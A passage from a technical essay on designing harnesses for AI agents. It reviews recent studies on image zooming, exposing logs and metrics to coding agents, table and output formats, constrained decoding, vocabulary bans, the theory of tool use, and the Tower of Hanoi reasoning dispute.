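The crop therefore makes two changes. It gives the model pixels it had not received, and it represents the region with 16 times as many tokens. The harness could make the second change alone by enlarging the 120 × 68 patch to 480 × 270. This might help the model read the patch, but it would add no information, and only new pixels extend the agent's perception in the strict sense.

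Models answer questions about small details more accurately when they are given a crop of the relevant region. *Zooming without Zooming* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2026) ran a substitution test with a perfect zoom, giving eight models 845 such questions, first with the full image and then with the relevant region. Average accuracy rose from 50% to 71%, and GPT-5.1's rose from 47% to 70%.

Models that choose their own crops gain far less. Wei and colleagues tested DeepEyes and Thyme, two models already trained to zoom, with and without the zoom tool on four benchmarks. DeepEyes averaged 74.4% with the tool and 72.4% without it, and Thyme averaged 74.0% and 73.4%. They conclude that zooming mostly makes evidence the model already has easier to use, and that training can give a model the same benefit without the tool. They concede in a footnote that zooming does add information when the software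 has downsampled the image, though their own training used full-resolution images.

Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, go further and argue that the returned image is usually redundant. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 65,000 examples of tool use. One received each crop, and the other received only a line of text saying that the image had been skipped. On V*, a test of finding small objects in large pictures, the version with crops scored 78.5% and the version without them scored 78.0%. Over six benchmarks, the version without crops scored slightly higher, at 71.2% against 69.8%, and was faster. They believe the useful part is the text the model writes before the crop arrives, which states where to look and what to look for.

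Their own results weaken this argument. Before this training, the original model answered directly without the tool and scored 80.6% on V* and an average of 73.9% over the six benchmarks, more than either trained version. The experiment therefore shows that crops were unnecessary in a setup where using the tool brought no gain over answering directly. It provides little evidence about setups where zooming helps, and it covers one base model and one training run of each version.

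A simpler explanation is that these models had not learned to use what the tool returned. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* by replacing the first crop with one of their own. When the new crop did not contain the object in question, DeepEyes still reported it as present 98.8% of the time. Another model, CodeV, made the opposite mistake, reporting the object as absent in 87.9% of the crops that did contain it. DeepEyes, CodeV and a third model called the tool on more than 94% of questions, but the tool raised their accuracy by at most 3.0 points and sometimes lowered it.

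Zhao and colleagues suspect that the training questions give models too little reason to look at the crop. If a model can answer most of them from the full image, it gets rewarded whether or not it looks. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B mainly on questions that it answered better with the correct crop, and its accuracy on V* rose from 78.5% to 90.1%. It also correctly recognised whether the object was in the crop 94.5% of the time. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from generally better vision, but the second result shows that a model can learn to read its crops.

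A zoom can help even when it adds no new pixels. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 2,753 cases in which a model answered wrongly from the full image but correctly once it also had the right crop from the original. They then replaced that crop with an enlarged view of the same region, made from the pixels the model already had. When the first image had 17 times fewer pixels than the original, close to the 16 in the example above, this fixed 47% to 73% of the failures. Enlarging a random region instead fixed 1% to 3%.

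New pixels were necessary to fix 23% to 50% of the failures at that level of downsampling, depending on the benchmark. The range was 12% to 23% when the first image had a quarter of the original's pixels. Text needed new pixels most often. Enlarging also helped less with text, where the benefit levelled off at four times the original height and width, compared with six to twelve times for objects. Even at full resolution, where a crop adds no pixels, the right crop raised the two Qwen models' scores on V* by 11 to 15 points.

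These results explain much of the disagreement. When the harness has shrunk the image a lot, zooming shows the model details it couldn't see before. Otherwise, it mostly makes visible details easier for the model to use. Agents that work on screens mainly read text, so they are likely to need the lost detail more often than the averages suggest. The harness usually has the original screenshot, and a crop from it uses no more tokens than a crop of the same size enlarged from the shrunken image, so the harness may as well send the original crop.

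Choosing the region is harder. Ge and colleagues supplied the correct regions in their main tests, but when the models had to pick regions from the heavily shrunken image, their boxes covered the target for only 19% to 62% of questions. All three models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Before relying on a zoom tool, a designer can swap in a wrong crop, as Zhao and colleagues did, and see whether the model notices. If it doesn't, its descriptions of a crop are not evidence that it checked anything.

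### Making hidden state visible

Some facts an agent needs never appear on a screen or in a file, such as how long a program takes to start or which script last changed an order. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes how a team at OpenAI made such facts available to Codex. Over five months, the team built an internal product of about a million lines without writing any code by hand. Early progress was slow, which Lopopolo attributes to missing tools and structure in the environment rather than to the model. As the agents wrote more code, people could no longer check it all, so the team gave Codex ways to check the running product.

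Codex could start a separate copy of the application for each change and open it in a browser. It could then record the page's structure and appearance, click through a sequence of steps and record the page again. Each copy also had its own logs (records of events), metrics (measurements such as response times) and traces (records of a request's path through the program and the time each part took). Codex could search all of these with query languages, and the system deleted them when the task ended. Because no other task wrote to them, a change in a measurement was easier to trace to the code Codex had just edited.

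With these in place, the team could give instructions such as "ensure service startup completes in under 800ms". The agent could time the startup, change something, restart the application and time it again, instead of only reading the code and guessing which parts were slow. In the notation of the first section, startup time was always part of the state sₜ, and the team changed the observation function to include it.

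The same approach would expose the second discount script in the web shop. If the shop logged each price change and the file that made it, a search for one order would return two subtractions from two files. The agent would then find the second script without first suspecting that it existed.

Lopopolo's team did the same with decisions that people had made in chat threads or shared documents. Codex had no access to these, so the team wrote them into files in the repository.

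Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand. The evidence is a company's account of its own product, with no comparison to an agent that lacked the logs or the browser. The team also changed many things at once, so the account shows that the approach is workable but not how much any part of it contributed. Lopopolo warns against assuming that the results will carry over to other projects without similar investment.

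### Too little or too much

The same team also gave its agent too much at first, by putting all its guidance into one large instruction file. According to Lopopolo, this file crowded out the task and the code, soon went out of date and was hard to check automatically. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents, and added automatic checks that those documents are current and link to each other.

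A short default view with a way to request more suits many kinds of observation, but the agent needs some sign that there is more to see. SWE-agent's file viewer, for example, shows how many lines lie above and below the window. If a shortened accessibility tree drops the elements below the window without indicating that they exist, the model has no reason to scroll. Harness code that cuts something out should therefore leave a brief note of what it cut and how to get it.

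The model also has to ask at the right times, and in the zoom experiments some models ask almost every time and gain little. The harness can make the choice instead. In the WorkArena results, switching from the tree to HTML lowered o3-mini's overall score by 7.6 points but raised its score on filtering, sorting and reading charts by 4.5 points. A harness that sent HTML only for those tasks might have done better than one that used either format throughout. Because that rule is based on these same results, a designer would have to confirm it on new tasks.

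For a model that handles long inputs well, the choice may depend on cost. With more reasoning, GPT-5.1 solved 73.3% of the WorkArena tasks from HTML and 55.8% from the tree, but HTML took about 8.4 times as many input tokens per step. The extra tokens could be worth it for correcting payroll records but not for sorting a list that someone will check anyway.

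## Choosing the form in which a problem is written down

A harness can give an agent the same order records as a table, as sentences or as a picture. The choice of form, or representation, doesn't change the facts, but it affects how much work the model must do to use them.

### Number scrabble

Herbert Simon illustrated this with a game called number scrabble. Two players take turns picking digits from 1 to 9, without repeats, and the first to hold any three that sum to 15 wins. Suppose Ann holds 2 and 8, Ben holds 4 and 5, and it is Ann's turn. Ben needs 6 to win, so Ann has to take it. To see whether 6 also sets up a win for her, she subtracts the sum of each pair of her digits from 15. With 2 and 6 she needs 7, with 6 and 8 she needs 1, and with 2 and 8 she needs 5, which Ben already has. Both 7 and 1 are free and Ben can take only one of them, so Ann wins with the other.

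Now put the digits in a magic square:

| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **9** | **5** | **1** |
| **4** | **3** | **8** |

Every row, column and diagonal sums to 15. Of the 84 ways to choose three of the nine digits, eight sum to 15, and these are the eight lines of the square. The game is therefore noughts and crosses. Ann's 6 goes in the top right corner, where it blocks Ben's diagonal and gives her two open lines. Anyone who has played noughts and crosses can see this without doing any arithmetic.

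The two versions are the same problem, because every legal move and every win in one has a counterpart in the other. They differ in how players search for winning triples. Players with a plain list do arithmetic on every turn to find them, while the person who drew the square did that arithmetic once for the whole game.

How much the square helps depends on the player. A program that already stores the eight triples gains nothing from it, while people gain a lot because they see lines quickly. A language model that receives the square as text gets a sequence of tokens in which the numbers in the row 2, 7, 6 are adjacent but those in the column 2, 9, 4 are not, so a layout that helps people may not help a model.

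### Grids and tables

In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, Levental (2026) asked three models to transcribe fifteen grids of 15 × 15 cells, each drawn as two images. One image showed empty and filled cells as the characters "." and "#", and the other showed them as white and black squares. Levental scored the transcriptions by F1, which combines the share of filled cells that the model found with the share of cells it reported as filled that were right.

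| Model | Characters | Squares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4% | 29.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8% | 28.7% |

Placing the correct number of filled cells at random in each grid would score close to 30%, so the models recovered little of the layout from the squares, although Gemini averaged 68% on the five emptiest grids. Gridlines barely helped Claude, which scored 32.6% with them. When Levental also printed a 0 or 1 inside each square on three of the grids, Gemini's score rose to 85.7% and Claude's to 79.6%, but ChatGPT's rose only to 51.1%. The study is small and used the companies' chat websites, but the main gaps are too large to be due to chance.

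Comparisons of text with images can be misleading if one of the two has an awkward layout. In *Lost in the Grid* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B identified the contents of a marked cell 62.1% of the time from an image and 27.5% from text. The text version put the mark in a second grid, so the model had to match positions across two grids. When brackets marked the character in the board itself, the model scored 85.8% from text on the same 240 items. All five models tested with this change improved, by 20.0 to 58.3 points.

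If a model does worse with an image of text than with the text itself, the designer can use a test from *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) to find out why. The model first transcribes the image, then answers from its own transcript in a separate call. Errors in the transcript point to a problem with reading. If the transcript is correct and the answer improves, the model can read the image but has trouble reading and reasoning in one pass.

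For tables, the usual choice is between formats that name the columns once and formats that repeat the names in every row. Here is one row of a table of orders in CSV, preceded by its header, and then in JSON:

```
order,total,discounts
812,40.00,2

{"order": 812, "total": 40.00, "discounts": 2}
```

When a table is written as JSON, each value is next to its column label, even in row 400, but the repeated labels push the values in a column further apart. The results in *TABQAWORLD* (2026) fit this. JSON did slightly better overall than Markdown and LaTeX, which name the columns once, and it helped with looking up values, but it did worse on calculations that go through several rows in order.

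Most of the differences in accuracy between table formats are small. In *TeleTables* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B answered 85.6% of questions correctly with HTML tables and 83.6% with either JSON or Markdown, while Markdown used 42% fewer tokens than HTML. Giving a model all three formats at once was not clearly better than giving it the best pair. Adding an image of the table as well used about 11,600 more tokens, and the two models tested that way did slightly worse.

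*OfficeQA Pro* (2026) found HTML better than Markdown for 7 of 11 agents, but if each format were equally likely to win, HTML would still do better for at least seven agents more than a quarter of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did substantially better with Markdown, so the best format depends on the model, as it did with HTML and accessibility trees. It also depends on the data. *LTEM* (2026), which proposes its own table format, compared six formats on five models and found that the rankings changed on a second dataset. Older models could be more sensitive to format. *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites 2024 work in which reordering the input or omitting the separators between its parts lowered performance by up to 20%.

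### Required output formats

Harnesses also prescribe the form of the model's output, because a program has to read it. A harness can ask for JSON in the prompt, and it can also enforce it. Enforcement, called constrained decoding, gives zero probability to every token that would break the format:

p′(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ∝ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) · v(xₜ)

Here p is the model's own probability for the next token xₜ, and v is 1 if the token is valid at that point and 0 otherwise.

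*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured separately how much accuracy models lose when they are asked for a format and when that format is enforced. Ten models answered problems in maths, science and logic in free text, JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. For the six open-weight models, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost no accuracy on average from the request. One of them, gpt-5.4-nano, performed well with enforced JSON but lost 59.4 points on the maths problems with enforced XML, where it tended to fill the answer field with a remark about how to proceed.

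*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite balance for three models. The request changed accuracy by between +5.7 and −3.4 points, while enforcement lowered it by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B is the only model in both studies, and the averages from Lee and colleagues imply a similar loss from enforcement, 2.1 points. The studies may therefore disagree about enforcement mostly because they tested different models. Their disagreement about the request is harder to explain. Qwen3-8B lost about 8 points when Lee and colleagues asked for JSON but at most 3.4 in the other study, perhaps because the tasks were different.

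A third study, *Constrained Decoding* (2026), found that enforcing the output format was consistently better than not enforcing it when the prompt and format were the same. The studies' results may differ partly because they scored malformed output differently. Lee and colleagues found no benefit when enforcement raised the share of valid output from 55.7% to 92.2%, because they searched malformed output for a correct answer and gave credit for it. A harness usually can't execute a malformed tool call, so an agent may gain more from enforcement than these accuracy results suggest.

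The studies agree more closely that models need room to reason before answering. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on hard maths problems. The model solved 60% with free-text reasoning and 51% in the provider's JSON mode, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers forced it to answer with a function call, it wrote the arguments without reasoning first and solved 10%. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Tam and colleagues described a similar problem in 2024, in which a JSON template can make the model fill in the answer before it has finished reasoning.

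The templates that Lee and colleagues used already put a reasoning field before the answer field, but the open-weight models still lost accuracy. It worked better to let the model answer freely in one call and put its answer into the required format in a second. Compared with a single call, this raised accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and lowered it significantly in 2, but it used roughly twice as many tokens. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before a single formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 combinations but reduced it in 11.

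### Forbidding certain words

In *Umwelt Engineering*, Jehu-Appiah (2026) restricted the words models could use when reasoning. He argues that a language model thinks only in words, so removing some should change what it can think. One ban covered "to have" as a main verb, so that "the argument has a flaw" became "a flaw appears in the argument". The other covered every form of "to be", a restriction known as E-Prime. Three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) answered 130 multiple-choice questions in seven categories, four times under each ban and four times without one. Of 4,680 planned trials, 4,470 finished. The table gives the accuracy without a ban and the change in points under each ban, with an asterisk where p < 0.05.

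| Task | No ban | "Have" banned | "Be" banned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical dilemmas | 76.6% | +19.1* | +15.5* |
| Classification | 93.0% | +6.5* | +3.1 |
| Judging how confident to be | 68.7% | +7.4 | −5.7 |
| Causal reasoning | 76.7% | +4.9 | +14.1* |
| Maths word problems | 92.5% | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| Analogies | 76.2% | −1.4 | −3.0 |
| Syllogisms | 100.0% | −2.1 | −3.4* |

Gemini produced most of the large gains. Its score on ethical dilemmas started at 41.7% and rose by 46.3 points without "have" and by 42.3 without "be". GPT-4o-mini gained 8.3 and 5.0 points on the same questions, but it lost 27.5 points on judging confidence when it could not use "be". Haiku, which already did well on most tasks, changed by less than 5 points. The models broke the ban on "be" in 51.9% of trials, so much of the data in the E-Prime column comes from answers that contained the verb.

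The bans came with long instructions and the control condition had nothing comparable, so the gains could have come from the extra care needed to follow them. Jehu-Appiah acknowledged this as the main limitation, but argued that the two bans served as controls for each other because both required similar care yet had opposite effects on judging confidence.

Five days later, Jehu-Appiah (2026) published a test with better controls, *Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints*, which used six models, the same seven task types and 15,600 planned trials. He added a ban on 20 filler words such as "very" and "just", which he expected to have no effect, and a prompt that told the model to check its assumptions and consider alternatives.

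| Condition | Accuracy, all trials |
| --- | --- |
| No ban | 83.0% |
| "Be" banned | 86.7% |
| Advice on reasoning | 87.2% |
| "Have" banned | 88.0% |
| Filler words banned | 89.0% |

The filler ban did best, and Jehu-Appiah withdrew his explanation. The contrast between the two original bans also disappeared, because both now improved judgements of confidence, by 7.7 points for the ban on "have" and 9.8 for the ban on "be". All four conditions still beat the control after he accounted for the repeated questions.

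These results show that the overall gain does not depend on removing "have" or "be". Longer answers can't explain the effect of the bans either, because the bans made answers shorter. Jehu-Appiah suggests that any restriction pushes a model away from fluent but shallow phrasing, though he formed this view after seeing the data. Merely adding an instruction may also have helped. The experiment did not test this with an equally long instruction that neither restricted words nor gave advice on reasoning.

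Both papers are preprints by one author. The second reports that the gain held across all six models, but its table shows GPT-4o-mini falling from 84.0% to 82.7% under the filler ban. *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* also questions whether gains from prompt techniques in general replicate, based on experiments with seven models. A filler ban is easy enough to try, but a designer shouldn't count on a 6-point gain.

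In the first paper, Jehu-Appiah also had Claude Haiku 4.5 reason about 17 debugging problems in sixteen different ways. None found more of the 51 known faults than the unrestricted model, which found 88.2%. Three of them together found all 51, but Jehu-Appiah chose those three using results on the same problems and did not compare them with three varied runs of the unrestricted model.

### A procedure for choosing a form

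A designer can start by listing the operations that the task requires, then ask which form makes each one a short step. Suppose the web shop's agent has to find every order that received a discount twice. The shop's log lists events by time:

```
09:14  order 812  discount  pricing.py
09:14  order 813  discount  pricing.py
09:15  order 812  discount  cart.py
```

The agent has to bring together all the events for one order and count them. In the log, those events may be hundreds of lines apart. Grouping by order puts them side by side:

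```
order 812:  09:14 discount pricing.py;  09:15 discount cart.py
order 813:  09:14 discount pricing.py
```

The log is better for finding out what happened just before the first double discount, because neighbouring events are on neighbouring lines. An agent that needs to answer both kinds of question may need both forms, or a way to request either. Small formatting choices also matter. Dates written as 2026-10-07 sort correctly as plain text, and an agent can add prices without converting them if they are all in cents.

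The two forms should contain the same information, or the test will also measure the effect of the extra facts. One way to check is to write a program that converts each form into the other and see whether any information is lost. If the harness added "2 discounts" to the first line, it would be doing the counting itself, which may be a good idea but changes more than the form.

The designer then tests the model that will do the job on the same items in both forms and compares the results item by item. Suppose that out of 200 items, the agent gets 30 right only with the grouped form and 12 right only with the log. The difference is 18/200, or 9 percentage points, with a standard error of √42/200, or 3.2 percentage points, so the grouped form is probably better for this model and task.

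The scoring also has to be equally accurate for both forms. Lee and colleagues found that their automatic scorer missed correct maths answers inside some kinds of markup, which made the formats look more harmful than they were. When they switched to a language model as the judge, the measured harm shrank.

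## Moving computation from the model to tools

Grouping the shop's log by order puts the events for one order side by side, but the model still has to count them. A designer can instead give the agent a tool that can count, such as a Python interpreter, so the model only has to write the program and read the result. How much this helps depends on what the model could have computed without the tool.

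### What a model can compute alone

A language model generates each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers, so for a text of a given length, the computation behind each token is limited, however hard the question is. A model that has to state the total of 400 orders immediately must fit every addition within this limit. If it instead writes a running total after each order, it can spread the additions over many tokens and refer back to earlier totals. Such written steps are usually called chain of thought. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work proved that a transformer, the usual kind of language model, can in principle solve any computationally tractable problem this way.

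In practice, each step uses tokens and may contain a mistake. If a model adds correctly 99.9% of the time and never catches its errors, it gets 400 additions in a row right only 67% of the time.

### Tools with finite and unbounded memory

In *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) work out how far a tool can extend a recurrent model, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. A transformer, by contrast, can look back over everything in its context window. A recurrent model with B bits of memory can be in at most 2ᴮ states. It therefore behaves like a finite-state machine, which a table can describe completely by listing the next state and output for each state and input.

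Suppose the tool's memory is finite too, with |M| possible states, and the tool accepts a fixed set of commands and has a fixed set of replies. Zubić and colleagues prove that a somewhat larger machine can then do without the tool. Its state is a pair (s, m), where s is the state of the original model and m is the state of the tool. Whenever the original model would send a command, the larger machine looks up the reply and the tool's next state in its own table, and moves straight to the new pair. Storing m takes

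⌈log₂ |M|⌉

bits, and the format of the messages adds at most a constant. A tool that only tracks whether the number of 1s in the input is odd has two states, so it is worth one bit. A tool with 1,024 states is worth ten.

The proof also requires the tool to read the input one symbol at a time with this same finite memory. Otherwise a one-bit tool could start with the answer to any yes-or-no question about the input, even one that no program can decide, and the memory limit would not cover the work of finding that answer.

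A finite tool can save a model a lot of work, but the two together still can't solve any class of problem that is beyond every finite-state machine. A tool with unbounded memory can make some of these problems solvable. Zubić and colleagues use the example of a tape, an endless row of cells, with commands to read the current cell, write to it, and move one cell left or right. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, consists of such a tape and a finite table of rules. The model takes the place of the table. It reads a cell, looks up the rule for that symbol and the current state, writes the new symbol, moves and repeats. It only has to remember the state of the machine it simulates and the last symbol it read. For a machine with |Q| states and |Γ| symbols, this takes on the order of log₂|Q| + log₂|Γ| bits. With a tape, a small model of fixed size can carry out any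 computation that a computer can, given enough time.

Suppose a model reads two strings of n bits, one after the other, and has to output whether they are equal. Without the tape, it must be in a different state after each of the 2ⁿ possible first strings, so it needs at least 2ⁿ states. If 0110 and 0111 left it in the same state, it would give the same answer for both when the second string was 0110, and one of those answers would be wrong. With the tape, a single small model handles every n by marking off the first bit of each string, then the second bit of each, and so on.

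The 2ⁿ states amount to only n bits of memory, which the model needs to store the first string. It fails once the string is longer than its memory. The tape moves this storage outside the model but does not reduce the total memory needed. Using the tape is also very slow. To compare two strings of 1,000 bits, the model has to make about two million one-cell moves back and forth along it, each with its own tool call. Zubić and colleagues make no claim about time, and a practical designer would offer one command that compares two files.

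The theorems concern expressivity, or what a model could do with suitable weights, and don't establish that training would find those weights. Zubić and colleagues also leave transformers as controllers to future work. A transformer's memory grows with its text, so the limits for a fixed memory don't carry over directly. The context window caps that growth, but the cap is high, since 200,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can encode about 3.3 million bits. For a transformer, external memory matters most when a task needs more text than the window can hold. That memory is usually a file, which the next section covers.

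### Computing within a token budget

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) give two arguments that do cover transformers. In tool-integrated reasoning, a model alternates between writing text and running code.

They begin with a random oracle, an imaginary function H that returns a random string of m bits for each new input and the same string whenever that input comes up again. Suppose a solution y* has to contain H(x). A model with access to H can call it. A model without access can only guess the string, and it guesses correctly with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If p and q are the probabilities of producing the solution with and without the tool, then

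q(y*) = p(y*) · 2⁻ᵐ

With m = 256, q is too small to matter in any number of attempts. A model with the tool can also produce anything a text-only model can, by not calling the tool. Lin and Xu therefore conclude that the set of solutions a model produces with at least some small probability ε is strictly larger with the tool.

This proves less about computation than it seems to. No procedure computes a random oracle, so the tool supplies information the model lacked, much as a database would. Lin and Xu name SHA-256, a standard function for producing digital fingerprints, as the practical counterpart, but a model could in principle compute it by writing out every step.

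Their other argument is about the length of such a write-up. They count every token in the prompt, the model's output and the tool's inputs and results, and require the total to stay within a budget B. Suppose checking one number in words takes 20 tokens, while the code for a loop that checks n numbers takes 50 tokens for any n. With a budget of 100,000 tokens, the model can check at most 5,000 numbers in words, but a 50-token loop can check ten million.

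As printed, the theorem fixes the problem size first and then claims an advantage for the tool under any token budget. That can't be right, because 100,000 tokens are ample for working through a problem of 1,000 numbers in words. The argument works in the proof, which fixes the budget before choosing the size. For every budget, there is a size beyond which only the program fits.

Even then, the number of tokens a tool saves depends on where the input and output are. One of Lin and Xu's examples is a system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, which a single call to a mathematical library can solve. The call is short only if the million coefficients are already in a file. A model that had to type them in would run out of tokens before the program started. Likewise, if the model must write out a result of a million lines, those lines take the same number of tokens whether or not a program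 computed them.

Lin and Xu also tested tool use on competition mathematics. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning to solve problems with a Python interpreter, then measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The test problems came from the AIME, a school competition, and Omni-MATH-512, a set of 512 hard problems from a larger collection.

| Test | Python, 1 attempt | Text only, 1 attempt | Python, 256 attempts | Text only, 256 attempts |
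| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 78.3% | 63.3% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 68.4% | 51.8% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 51.3% | 35.9% | 82.0% | 68.4% |

Each AIME has only 30 problems, so the gaps at 256 attempts are just two and three problems. The result on Omni-MATH-512 is firmer, since the model with Python solved about 79 problems that the text-only model never solved in 256 attempts and failed on about nine that the text-only model solved. Those nine show that a model that could ignore its tool won't necessarily do so when that would be better.

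The gap probably reflects training as well as the tool, because Lin and Xu label the text-only model in these results Qwen3-8B, which suggests it is the original model and not the text-only version they also trained. Training alone may not explain the gap, though. In earlier work, reinforcement learning on text alone improved a model's first attempt, but the untrained model did better when both had many attempts. Here the model with Python stayed ahead up to 256 attempts.

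Lin and Xu expected critics to argue that Python helps only with problems that are mostly calculation, so they had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate how far a standard algorithm would solve each problem. Even on the problems with the lowest ratings, the model with Python was about 9 points ahead of the model without it at 256 attempts. The transcripts suggest that the model did the reasoning and left the repetitive calculation to Python. One problem asked how many pairs (m, n), each up to 100, allow a polygon with m sides of one length and n sides of another to fit inside a certain circle. The model worked out an equation that has a solution when such a polygon exists, then wrote a short program that tested all 10,000 pairs and printed one number.

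### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. A short program generates them all:

```
def hanoi(n, source, spare, target):
    if n > 0:
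        hanoi(n - 1, source, target, spare)
        print(source, target)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, source, target)

hanoi(20, "A", "B", "C")
```

To solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, the program moves the top 19 out of the way, moves the largest, and then puts the 19 back on top. At about five tokens per move, the model would need 5.2 million tokens to write out every move, but it can write the program in fewer than a hundred. This saving disappears if the harness gives the model everything the program prints, so the program should write the moves to a file instead. A second program can then check them and return one line that confirms the number of moves and the final position.

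The Tower of Hanoi became the centre of a dispute in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). The paper used four puzzles, each at increasing sizes, to test models that reason at length before they answer. The models had no tools and had to write out the complete list of moves, and a simulator checked every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, and it was close to zero beyond a certain size, which differed by model. As the models approached that size, they also wrote less reasoning, although most of their token budget was still available.

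Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Performance did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same problem size. They take this as evidence of a limit on reasoning. For a designer, it suggests that the difficulty was in carrying out hundreds of steps exactly, which programs do well.

The best-known objection, by Lawsen, is that the models ran out of tokens. The prompt required them to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a possible solution. If a model rewrote the list at every move, the number of tokens would grow with the square of the number of moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) gives the estimate as 5(2ⁿ − 1)² plus a constant.

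| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Tokens if rewritten at every move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 155 | 4,805 |
| 6 | 63 | 315 | 19,845 |
| 7 | 127 | 635 | 80,645 |
| 8 | 255 | 1,275 | 325,125 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 5,115 | 5.2 million |
| 12 | 4,095 | 20,475 | 84 million |

The models had up to 64,000 tokens. By this estimate they would run out at seven disks, although Su and colleagues put the largest solvable size at seven or eight. A single list would still fit at 12 disks.

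The models do not seem to have rewritten the list that often. Su and colleagues repeated the one-answer version with up to eight disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached the limit, but accuracy still collapsed. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move usually came early, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, but they dropped the sizes above 12 disks to meet the objection. It is harder to rule out a weaker form of the objection, that the models cut their reasoning short because a complete answer would be very long.

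Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by asking for only a few moves at a time. Each request started from the position the previous answer had reached, so no answer was long. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times at each size from three to ten disks, and it still failed consistently from about eight. When two copies of the model took turns and shared a memory, problems began at four disks. The pair mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

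Short requests make each answer shorter, but the model must still get the same number of moves right. Small error rates therefore add up, as Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. If each move is right 99% of the time, success falls from 73% at five disks to 28% at seven and 8% at eight, so a small, steady error rate can produce what looks like a sudden collapse.

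A steady error rate doesn't fully explain these failures, however. It would put the first mistake at about the same move whatever the size of the puzzle, but Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude got past move 100 with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve. They also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's output to test whether random token choices were causing the failures. The model then collapsed at eight disks, where its accuracy had previously been 18.2%.

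In another puzzle in the Apple study, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues point out that some of the study's versions were impossible, because no solution exists for six or more pairs with a boat for three. When they tested only solvable versions, Gemini solved the puzzle reliably even with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted their results to fewer than six pairs, but maintain that the models they tested mostly failed with just three, where the solution takes 11 moves.

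Su and colleagues also gave the models an interactive environment. The model moved one disk at a time by calling a tool, which tracked the disks for it, blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without extended reasoning, did worse this way than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and their performance collapsed at a smaller number of disks. They tended to move in loops. With eight disks, when a model returned to an earlier position, it repeated its previous moves from there about 40% of the time. Su and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

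The tool stored the position and checked the rules, but the model still had to work out the next move hundreds of times in a row, which was apparently the harder job. The interface may also have made choosing moves harder, because a model that writes the whole solution at once can follow a pattern it learned in training, whereas a model that chooses one move at a time has to find its place in the pattern at every call. A designer who adds a tool and sees no gain should therefore check which part of the work the tool does.

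None of these three studies let a model run a program that generates the moves. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools deliberately, because they wanted to measure reasoning and the standard solution is probably in the models' training data. They compare this to a mathematics teacher who forbids software in an exam to find out what the student understands. That is a fair reason for their experiment, but we can learn little from their results about agents that have an interpreter. They also doubt that a model which can't follow a long series of steps could write complex code. The Hanoi program is a counterexample to the general worry, because a model has to get only five lines right to write it, compared with thousands of moves to write the list. Long lists are also possible, since one later system wrote out a million moves correctly by checking small steps, as the section on catching errors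 describes.

### Problems longer than the training examples

Malach and colleagues, also at Apple, trained small models to use tools and tested whether they could then solve problems much longer than any in their training data, an ability called length generalization. They focused mainly on state space models, of which Mamba is the best known. These are recurrent models whose memory use and computation per token stay the same however long the text gets.

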